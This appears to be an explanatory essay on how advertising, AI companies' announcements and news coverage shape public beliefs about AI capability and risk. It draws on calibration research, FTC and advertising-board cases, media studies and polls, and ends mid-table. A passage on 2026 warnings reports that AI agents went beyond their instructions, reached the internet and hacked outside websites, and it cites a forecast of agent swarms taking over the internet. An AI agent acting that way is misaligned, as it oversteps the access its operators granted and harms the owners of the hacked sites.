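# How advertising, AI companies and the news shape public beliefs about what AI can do and how dangerous it is

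## What it means for the public to be well calibrated about AI

People learn about artificial intelligence (AI) partly by using it and partly from what others say about it. Advertisers promote AI products, the companies that build them publish demonstrations, safety reports and sometimes warnings, and journalists cover all of this. The best-known products are chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained to predict text.

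Advertising, AI companies and the news shape two kinds of beliefs about AI. A capability belief concerns what AI can do now or will soon be able to do, such as whether a chatbot can fill in a tax return. A risk belief concerns how likely or how severe a harm from AI is. The harm might be a wrong answer to a medical question, or it might be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The risk of AI causing either of the last two is called existential risk.

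The public is well calibrated about AI when its beliefs about what AI can do and how dangerous it is match the facts. People may think AI more or less able than tests show, and either mistake can lead to poor decisions about when to use it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI based on a believed success rate, which may differ from the true one. A worker who believes the rate is 70% when it is 65% may hand over too much. A worker who underestimates the rate does more by hand, which avoids some bad hand-overs but also forgoes some of the gains from using AI.

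An advertisement can make the public right or wrong about AI only through several steps. Someone has to put out a message, people have to come across it, and some of them have to change a belief. The new belief then has to affect whether they act on an AI system's output (researchers call this reliance) or which laws they favour. The effect can fade at any step, so each needs its own evidence. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects of it stand out. Framing had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour.

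People's statements about their own behaviour aren't reliable either. In the experiment reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but the actual rate of use on that task was 54%.

### Why a correct average can hide a public that is wrong

Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly. Half the public believes it gets 90% right, and the other half believes it gets 50% right. The average belief is 70%, so the average error is zero, but every person is off by 20 points.

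Suppose a chatbot scores 70% on a test, and half the public believes it scores 90% while the other half believes it scores 50%. The average belief is correct, but each person is off by 20 points. If an advertisement raises everyone's estimate by 10 points, to 100% and 60%, the average becomes 10 points too high. The typical error stays at 20 points, because the first group's error grows to 30 and the second group's shrinks to 10. If a newspaper instead prints the test results and everyone moves halfway towards the truth, to 80% and 60%, the typical error falls to 10 points. The average belief doesn't change, so an analyst who looked only at averages would report that the article had no effect.

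So a finding that a message "raised people's estimate of AI by 10 points" does not show whether the message helped. That depends on the truth, on where each person started and, to a small extent, on how error is measured. If the analyst squares each error before averaging, so that large errors count for more, the advertisement above did make things worse, raising the average from 400 to 500.

### Confidence in one's own answers

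Calibration also applies to how confident people are in their beliefs. Under the standard definition, given in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), a person is well calibrated if, over the long run, the share of their answers that are correct equals the probability they gave them. For example, about 80% of the claims they rate at 80% should be true. Someone who is 90% confident but right 75% of the time is overconfident, and someone who is right more often than they expect is underconfident.

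Calibration can only be judged over many answers. If someone gives a claim a 70% chance and it turns out false, that alone doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. But if a judge assigns 70% to 10,000 independent claims and only 25 are true, something is plainly wrong with the judge's estimates (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1982, *Calibration of probabilities*).

In a 1980 experiment, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 500 general-knowledge questions, such as which of two cities has more people, to 12 people with no training, 15 who had practised with feedback on their calibration, and eight experts who had read the research on overconfidence, including themselves. The untrained group's average confidence was 5.7 points higher than its share of correct answers. The experts' was 6.8 points lower, because they knew about overconfidence and had overcorrected for it. The two groups did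 not differ significantly on the squared measure of miscalibration. The experiment was small and did not involve AI, but it is probably relevant to efforts to counter AI hype with warnings, which could also lead people to overcorrect.

The same experiment showed a subtler fault. Confidence should drop on hard questions by as much as accuracy does, but participants' confidence dropped by less. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the change in confidence between easy and hard questions by the change in accuracy, so a perfect score was 1. The untrained group scored 0.37 and the experts 0.60.

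### Trust in a machine

Engineers faced a version of this problem with autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which became a founding text on the problem, treats reliance as a behaviour and trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person towards a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust a system and still leave it off for lack of time, or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

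Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can actually do. Overtrust, where trust exceeds capability, can lead to misuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, people may reject a useful tool, as some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See called this distrust, but *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which applies their model to chatbots and the false statements they produce, uses the clearer term "undertrust".

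Trust needs more than the right overall level, and Lee and See add two further properties. One is resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Suppose two more invented chatbots are right 40% and 95% of the time, and a user's trust in them is 65 and 70 out of 100. The user's average trust equals the chatbots' average accuracy, 67.5, but the user barely distinguishes a poor tool from an excellent one. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff measured much the same fault when they found that people's confidence responded only weakly to difficulty.

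Specificity is how much people's trust depends on the particular function or moment. People who trust a chatbot with grammar but not with legal citations show functional specificity. If they also revise their trust when a new version comes out, or when they move to a task the system handles less well, they show temporal specificity.

A question like "How much do you trust AI?" has no correct answer because it lumps together many systems and tasks. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a paper on explainable AI, reports that much research still measures trust with one overall self-rating, even though calibration is a relation between trust and capability. Other researchers count how often users follow an AI's advice. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that they link this count to both trust calibration and appropriate reliance, which are different concepts.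 Someone may follow advice out of haste without trusting it much, so a study of one should not be treated as a study of the other.

### Why beliefs about danger are harder to score

Some risk beliefs are as easy to check as capability beliefs. If people believe that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice one time in ten, testers can ask it a thousand medical questions and count the dangerous answers. This method doesn't work for large events that would happen only once, such as an AI catastrophe, because there are no repeated trials to count.

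Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of many similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that human extinction through AI has no reference class. In their view, past animal extinctions and industrial revolutions are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Researchers who want to judge the accuracy of public beliefs about this risk therefore need a stand-in for the true risk.

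Expert opinion is the obvious standard for judging public beliefs, but experts disagree. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants spent months trying to change one another's minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction through AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of predicting events) gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which may raise the experts' estimates.

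Expert forecasts also depend on how a question defines its target. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but whose median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), concede that their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, but still count AI researchers among the people best placed to make an informed guess. That seems fair, but an informed guess is a weak standard for judging the public's beliefs. A gap between the public and the experts on existential risk shows that they disagree, but not who is wrong.

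Short-term forecasts can be checked, so perhaps the people who get them right deserve more weight on long-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) tested this in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. It found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did.

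Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason for doubt by imagining two forecasters. One always knows the true probability, and the other is identical except that they never go below 1%. The second forecaster would exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk 10,000-fold. But a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the first outscore the second under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A track record on everyday questions can therefore hardly reveal this kind of error.

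The tournament's organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts, because those predictions could be scored immediately. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who did this best put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for those who did it worst. This may mean that people who are better at judging others' arguments see less danger, or only that the best predictors knew their colleagues well.

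Beliefs about AI risk can also be checked for consistency. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes the method for AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to people. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, so someone who gives an AI catastrophe 10% and no catastrophe 70% has made a mistake, and we can tell without waiting until 2100. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two ways, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw example odds for other rare events. Consistency checks can reveal errors, but they can't show that an estimate is right, since someone who gives catastrophe 99% and no catastrophe 1% passes, as does someone who gives the reverse.

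Researchers also cannot infer how dangerous a person thinks AI is from how capable they think it is. Someone may think AI is weak but dangerous because they expect hospitals to hand decisions to software that cannot make them. Someone else may think it is highly capable but safe because they trust its developers or regulators. A message can change one belief without changing the other, so pollsters who want to measure both need to ask about each separately.

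### Wording frames and content frames

Framing can mean giving the same information in different words (a wording frame) or selecting different information (a content frame). Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls the resulting effects equivalency and emphasis framing effects, respectively. In the classic wording experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of respondents chose the certain programme. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths (400 people will die, or a one-in-three chance that nobody will), and 78% chose the gamble.

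Saying that an AI system is "right 70% of the time" or "wrong 30% of the time" states the same fact in different words, whereas a news story about software that spots tumours and one about software that invents court cases contain different information.

The distinction matters for calibration because a wording frame gives readers no new information. If two groups read the same fact in different words and come away with different estimates of how often a chatbot is right, at least one group is wrong. A content frame can give readers new information, so a change in their estimates may be learning. Someone who lowers an inflated estimate after reading about a chatbot inventing court cases has come closer to the truth, even if the journalist picked the story for its drama.

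It is not always clear whether two phrases differ only in wording. Druckman counts phrases as equivalent only where researchers can clearly establish that they are, which is difficult for some descriptions of AI. "The model thinks" and "the model calculates" might describe the same process, or the first might add the claim that the system has something like a mind. Anthropomorphic language describes a system in terms of human abilities or traits, and a researcher who treats it as only a difference in wording has already assumed that it adds no such claim.

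### What each kind of study can establish

Researchers can count how often advertisements promise time savings or news stories mention danger, but they can't tell from those counts who saw the messages or whether they believed them. Pollsters measure what people say they believe on a given date, in answer to a particular wording. If public concern and news coverage rise together, the coverage may have raised concern, journalists may be responding to it, or a new product may be driving both. To compare poll answers with test results, researchers also need a test and a poll question about the same ability.

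Experiments are the best way to establish cause. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different texts, so that apart from chance only the text can explain a difference in their answers. But the setting is unrealistic, because respondents read what the researcher gives them, whereas outside the laboratory people skip most messages and see others with the opposite slant. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic experiments, where respondents saw competing frames.

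Historians of earlier technologies can trace events across a whole society, from the sales pitch to what customers did and who got hurt. But they have only one course of events to study, and prices, laws and the product itself changed along with the messages, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the messages. How closely a drug or a car resembles a chatbot is also a matter of judgement, however much historians know about the drug or the car.

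## What advertisers, AI companies and the news say about AI

### Advertisements

In February 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran its first Super Bowl commercial, a minute of animation that placed the chatbot in a line of inventions going back to fire and the wheel but made no claim that anyone could test. In one of Google's commercials for the same game, a Wisconsin cheese seller had Google's chatbot, Gemini, write a product description, which claimed that Gouda made up 50 to 60% of the world's cheese consumption. A blogger pointed out that this was wrong, and Google cut the figure. The original version had accidentally given viewers a fair picture of chatbots at the time, which made errors like this one. A year later Amazon joked about the fear of AI by having the actor Chris Hemsworth imagine ways its Alexa+ assistant might kill him, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude,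 mocked chatbots that slip sales pitches into personal advice.

Little of this is true or false. Smaller companies have made claims that a tester can check, and some of them have ended up in front of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising. In September 2024 the agency began a campaign against false AI claims called Operation AI Comply. It has since brought or resolved more than a dozen AI cases, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb in *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026). Here are seven from that period:

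| Company | What it promised | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv Technologies (November 2024) | AI security scanners that detect weapons and ignore laptops and lunchboxes | Evolv could not support the claim |
| IntelliVision (January 2025) | Face recognition free of racial and gender bias | Testing found problems with race and gender like those of rival products |
| DoNotPay (February 2025) | "The world's first robot lawyer", as good as a human one | The company had no lawyers test the quality of its work |
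| Workado (April 2025) | A detector that tells AI text from human text with 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general text |
| Growth Cave (January 2026) | Software that automates nearly all the work of running an online course | Customers did most of the work by hand |
| Air AI (March 2026) | AI that replaces customer-service staff and earns small businesses substantial sums | Some customers lost as much as $250,000 |
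| Cox Media Group (May 2026) | AI that targets advertisements using overheard conversations | The service did not do this |

Workado's claim was the easiest to check because it included a number. The company advertised its detector as 98% accurate, but the FTC cited independent testing in which it was right 53% of the time on general writing, about as good as a coin toss on an even mix of human and machine text. Workado had told buyers that it developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the agency alleged that it had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing. The detector may have done better on essays, but buyers who saw only the 98% figure would not have known to limit its use to them. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence.

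Most of these companies settled, so no court ruled on whether the allegations were true. Companies can also owe much less than the judgment against them. Air AI's settlement came with an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 because the company and its operators could not pay.

Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms sold a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly used AI to pick up conversations from people's smart devices and aim local advertisements at them. In May 2026 the FTC announced that the three firms would pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving their customers, and in August the FTC (2026) finalised the orders. A lawyer at Frankfurt Kurnit, a firm that advises on advertising law, writes that new acquaintances ask about phone eavesdropping more than any other subject. The lawyer partly blames Silicon Valley for spending two decades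 marketing itself to advertisers as omniscient. This is one person's impression, but it's plausible that false marketing claims can mislead both customers and the public. The businesses that bought Active Listening overestimated it, and people who heard about it had a new reason to fear their phones.

The FTC's enforcement record on AI marketing can only contain overstatement, because people don't complain to the agency that a company understated what its chatbot can do. We also can't tell from these cases how common overstatement is, because regulators choose whom to pursue and their choices change. In December 2025, for example, the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of facilitating fake reviews, after deciding that the original complaint fell short of the agency's standards.

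### How a ruling establishes what an advertisement conveyed

To find an advertisement misleading, a regulator has to establish what people took it to mean, which is often harder than testing the product. The US advertising industry has its own body for judging whether ads mislead, the National Advertising Division, which reviews national campaigns after a complaint or on its own initiative. Companies follow its rulings voluntarily.

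The National Advertising Division judges an advertisement by its net impression, the message its words and pictures give together. In its Apple decision, it said that advertisers must be able to support every message their advertising reasonably conveys, including those they did not intend (National Advertising Division, 2025). In its Microsoft decision a few weeks later, it added that a misleading message need be only one of several reasonable readings, and that a literally true statement can still mislead (National Advertising Division, 2025). So the division may fault an advertisement that most viewers understood correctly.

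Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in June 2024, and put the iPhone 16 on sale that September before any of the features were ready. Its website listed them under the words "Available Now". Apple released the first features at the end of October, the image generators and the link to ChatGPT on 11 December, and a feature that picks out urgent notifications on 31 March 2025. A footnote led to small print at the bottom of the page: "Some features will become available in software updates in the coming months." The National Advertising Division found that readers could reasonably take everything on the list to be ready, and that small print cannot correct a headline it contradicts. Apple disagreed with the findings about features it had since released, but promised to follow the division's recommendations.

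Apple had also promoted a cleverer version of Siri that would understand a user's personal information and act across apps. PhoneArena's *This is how much eligible U.S. iPhone users might receive* describes the commercial, in which the actor Bella Ramsey sees someone waving at her at a business event, can't remember his name and asks Siri. Siri could not do this when the commercial ran, and it still couldn't in April 2025. Apple permanently withdrew the commercial during the inquiry, so the division never ruled on it.

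Anyone who trusted Apple's web page in the autumn of 2024 would have expected too much of the iPhone's image tools until about Christmas, and too much of Siri throughout. AI products change so quickly that an exaggerated claim can become accurate within months, and a mistaken belief may turn out to be a reasonable forecast. Regulators and pollsters therefore have to ask what date such a belief refers to before they can judge it.

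Microsoft's case concerned Copilot, an AI assistant for its office software, and was decided partly in the company's favour. The division accepted that Copilot could summarise documents and draft text as advertised. It also found that Microsoft's wording implied that Copilot worked with files of any size, when it could summarise only up to about 80,000 words and rewrite only up to about 3,000. Microsoft provided usage data showing that very few people ran into these limits, and the division let the claims stand. That was sensible consumer protection, but a researcher measuring calibration would still count the belief that Copilot works with files of any size as wrong, even if it rarely caused anyone problems.

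Microsoft had also advertised that the share of users who "say they are more productive" rose from 67% after six weeks to 70% after ten and 75% later, based on a survey of 885 people who used Copilot at work. The division objected that the survey measured how productive people felt, and that people who know Copilot is a productivity tool may expect to feel more productive. It found that the word "say" did not fix the problem, because readers would still take such exact percentages as a measurement of output. The share may also have risen partly because people who got nothing out of Copilot had stopped using it by week ten. Microsoft dropped other claims before the division could examine them, so their accuracy remains unknown. These included claims that Copilot users finished everyday tasks 29% faster and that companies could expect returns of 112% to 457% over three years.

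The division had no survey of what consumers understood in either case. When it has no survey, it uses its own expertise to "step into the shoes of the consumer". On that basis, it concluded in the Copilot case that customers might confuse Copilot's chat window, which produces only text, with the versions inside Word and PowerPoint, which create documents and slides. Microsoft's limited customer feedback showed no sign of this confusion.

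A consumer perception survey would replace the judge's guess with data. Researchers typically show one group the advertisement and another group a version without the disputed claim, then ask both what message they took from it. Such a survey usually covers one advertisement and the likely buyers of one product.

In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle claims that it had sold iPhones by advertising Siri features that did not exist. It admitted no wrongdoing. *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (Berg, 2026) reports that Apple had argued it had already delivered nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features and had made clear from the start that they would come in stages. The buyers' side surveyed consumers and calculated that the Siri marketing had raised the price people would pay by 5.5%. That is $61 a phone on an average price of about $1,110, or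 $2.26 billion across 37 million phones, about nine times the settlement. Buyers who file a claim will get between $25 and $95 a phone, and 9to5Mac reports that the final hearing on payouts is set for September 2027.

The 5.5% is an estimate of what the promise was worth to buyers. It does not measure how many of them thought the new Siri already worked, since someone might pay extra for a feature due in the spring. The buyers' own lawyers paid for the survey, and because the case settled, no court will test it. According to Loeb & Loeb, the lawyers also conceded that the law was unclear on whether buyers could show they had relied on claims about AI at all.

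None of these methods measures what the public believes. A ruling covers one campaign and is based on an imagined reasonable reader, and a survey for a lawsuit covers people who might have bought the product. Millions of others never saw the web page, or saw it and did not believe it.

### What AI companies announce about their own systems

AI companies also shape beliefs without buying advertising, mainly through demonstrations. In December 2023 Google published a video in which Gemini appeared to chat with someone about drawings and objects moving in front of a camera. Google's staff had given it still images and typed prompts, and shortened its replies. Google later unlisted a Gemini demonstration after the National Advertising Division inquired. A demonstration can mislead even when every output is real, because the company chooses which outputs to show.

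When OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early LLM, in February 2019, it both showed off the model and warned about it, and people still argue about that decision. OpenAI published a long, fluent news story that GPT-2 had written about English-speaking unicorns, and disclosed that it had taken ten tries to get it. But it held back the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Meanwhile, many journalists had told their readers that the AI was too dangerous to release. GPT-2 was much weaker than later chatbots, so readers who took this literally overestimated it. OpenAI's worry about large amounts of machine-written text was reasonable, though early.

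In 2026 the warnings became far more drastic. That September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He warned that without a slowdown, AI could within six to twelve months be capable of leading a swarm of agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) that could take over the entire internet. The same month, OpenAI delayed the launch of its newest model over safety concerns. By then both companies, like others in the industry, had disclosed cases in which their agents had gone beyond their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites. The Associated Press reported all this in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating the two companies but declined to comment further.

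### Do warnings of danger work as advertising?

Some critics think that warnings like these are a sales technique. In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims but presents them as a threat instead of a promise. Vinsel was criticizing academics and journalists, who win attention and funding by worrying about powers that a technology does not have. The fear of eavesdropping phones fits this pattern, because people who fear "Active Listening" believe the sales pitch for it.

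The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect it to bring doom share an exaggerated idea of its power. AI companies gain from that idea. Investors who hear that a product might take over the internet may decide it is worth a lot, and politicians may decide they need the company's advice. People also talk less about ordinary faults, such as invented facts, that would put buyers off.

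Defenders of the companies reply that advertisers don't usually publish their own products' failures. This is partly convincing. An agent that hacks a website has shown skill, so even that disclosure can flatter the product. But the agent has also disobeyed its instructions, which would worry a business considering giving an agent access to its accounts. OpenAI's delay is harder to explain as marketing, since a company can't sell a model it hasn't launched. Amodei's call for a slowdown falls somewhere in between. A general slowdown would reduce sales for both Anthropic and its rivals, but a company near the front might be content to have everyone stop where they are.

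People with much less to sell than AI companies give similar warnings, so the companies did not invent the worry as marketing. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, has warned of them from a university post. In the survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Still, researchers may gain funding and standing when people think their subject matters. Superforecasters, who have little stake in AI, put the risk of extinction much lower than AI experts did.

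The argument about motives seems to me beside the point for calibration, though it is a good reason to check.

A company's sincerity or profit motive doesn't show whether its warning is accurate. Amodei's warning is easier to check than most talk of catastrophe because it comes with a date. By September 2027, observers will be able to say whether AI has become capable of anything like what he described. Only experiments can settle the separate question of whether such warnings lead people to think AI is more capable.

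### News and social media

Researchers have studied what people think about AI far more often than what people read about it. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% used surveys, and only 3.2% (about eight) analysed news media. Their search was for work on public opinion, so it will have missed some studies of news alone, but the imbalance is large.

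*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) analysed 5,846 articles from popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. It used frame semantics, a method that sorts words by the situation they call up. "Threaten", for example, implies a danger, its source and someone who faces it, so the method can find sentences in which AI is the source. Coverage of AI grew tenfold after the launch. Journalists also linked AI more closely with danger and risk, and gave more room to experts and political leaders.

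British headlines from the same months were even gloomier. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *What they're not telling you about ChatGPT*, sorted 671 UK news headlines from January to May 2023 by theme, and the largest group, more than a third, warned of impending danger. The articles may have been calmer, since editors write headlines to get people to click, but many people read only the headline.

*AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how US news, press releases from research organisations, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit covered the use of LLMs for health over the two years from December 2022. The researchers gathered 62,783 English-language items that mentioned both LLMs and health, and had an LLM discard those that did not discuss using the technology for health, which left 21,773. Software then scored each item's emotional tone from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive).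 News was roughly neutral on average and the other four channels were positive, with YouTube and TikTok the most positive. Tone became more positive over the two years.

They also recorded whether each item told the story of a particular case or set it in a wider social context, and whether it explained that an LLM generates text by probability instead of looking up answers:

| Channel | Items | Particular case | Wider context | Explained how LLMs work |
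|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 74.9% | 31.5% | under 3% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 63.5% | 12.7% | under 3% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 42.9% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 61.9% | 7.1% | 0.2% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 49.8% | 6.2% | 1.1% |

The last column is probably the most important for calibration. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine has no reason to expect it to invent a source, and hardly any journalist in the sample gave readers a reason to. Stories about single cases have a similar weakness, because a reader who learns that ChatGPT diagnosed one rare disease, or gave one patient bad advice, still doesn't know how often it does either.

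Zhou and colleagues conclude that public discussion lacks a thorough account of the risks. This seems a little harsh on the news, where 78.9% of items mentioned problems with the quality of information, such as invented facts or bias, and 61.5% mentioned risks to individuals, such as relying too much on AI. But most of these mentions concerned isolated errors, so the criticism is fairer if it is about depth. It is fairest for TikTok and Reddit, where posters seldom raised risks to the relationship between patients and the people who care for them (3.3% and 6.2% of items). People also discussed using chatbots for therapy and companionship most often on those two channels, and these are the uses in which that relationship matters most.

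The measurements are rough. The tone software counts emotional words without regard to what they describe, so an article about an AI that finds tumours early may score as negative because it contains words like "cancer" and "pain". News that scores as neutral may therefore be more favourable to AI than its score suggests. The researchers used an LLM to label risks, and its agreement with human labels on 100 items was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each item also counts equally, regardless of how many people saw it.

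The same study tested how far people describe AI as if it were human. The researchers blanked out the AI's name in each sentence and had a language model judge whether a human pronoun, such as "she", or a non-human one, such as "it", fitted the gap better. In every channel, the non-human pronoun fitted better in most sentences. Press releases contained the least anthropomorphic language, and the strongest examples came from TikTok and Reddit, where some people wrote that a chatbot cared about them. So the press does not constantly treat chatbots as people, at least when writing about health.

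Whether coverage is mainly positive or alarmed depends on the topic and the medium. The tone was alarmed in UK headlines in early 2023, close to neutral in health news, and enthusiastic in health videos. All three studies end by December 2024, before companies reported agents that hacked websites and Amodei called for a slowdown, so they don't show the tone of news in 2026.

Company influence on the news is clearest in what journalists choose to cover. *An Industry-Led Debate?* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from six UK news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the people and organisations cited came from industry, about twice the share from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The study came years before ChatGPT, and journalists have since quoted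 more politicians and experts, which may have reduced the companies' share. Of the health news items that Zhou and colleagues collected, 42.4% were about economic matters, often the fortunes of companies.

A journalist may quote an executive in order to disagree, so counting an article's sources doesn't show whether the reporter copied a company's claims. A researcher would have to trace individual claims from press release to article to see which ones reporters had checked. Even the Associated Press story from September 2026, which covers a government investigation of AI companies and is hardly promotional, includes Amodei's forecast about a swarm taking over the internet but no outside expert's view of whether that is likely.

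## What polls show and whether news coverage moves them

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 US adults, and 64% said that AI was developing too quickly. A quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say it was developing too quickly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

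Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). When leaders of AI companies warn about AI, they are addressing a public that mostly distrusts them, since only 3% had a lot of trust in these leaders and 74% had little or none.

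An earlier review by the research centre GovAI, *What does the public think about AI?*, found mixed evidence on whether people were more positive or negative about AI. Recent US polls lean more clearly negative. In a survey from early 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years and 17% positively. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% thought the reverse. But in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI and wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

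In 2026, the polling company Ipsos ran its fifth yearly survey of attitudes to AI, covering 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. On average across the countries, 54% said AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, and 66% expected a greater impact in the next three to five, according to Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's effect on society mixed, while 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

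People in Jakarta and Berlin can use much the same chatbots, so the technology probably explains little of the regional gap. Differences in news coverage might explain it, but so might hopes for economic growth, trust in government, or the translation of "nervous". In countries where many people are offline, online polls also reach mainly better-off people, who may expect more from AI than the rest of the population. To attribute the gap to the media, researchers would have to compare what people in each region read and watch.

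### How the wording changes the result

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asks people whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Three months earlier, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults about concern and excitement separately. It found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*.

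The difference between Quinnipiac's 80% and Pew's 52% in the summer may not mean that concern fell, because the two polls group people differently. Someone who is quite worried and just as excited counts as concerned in Quinnipiac's poll but falls into the middle group in Pew's. Adding that group's 37% to Pew's 52% gives 89%, so the two polls may be consistent.

Poll results vary even more on questions about catastrophe. The polling company YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Quinnipiac's figure for all adults that month was 73%. Its question used the phrase "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is hard to deny of a future technology, whereas YouGov's describes the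 actual end of humanity. The two pollsters also recruit different respondents, so wording may not account for the whole gap.

A threat to survival and the end of the human race are different events, and someone can consistently worry about one and not the other, so these are not wording frames in the strict sense. A trend is only meaningful if the pollster has asked the same question each time, and few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long.

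### Pew's series from 2021 to 2026

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement six times. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, with the age breakdown from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points, with wider margins for single age groups.

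| Dates of survey | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
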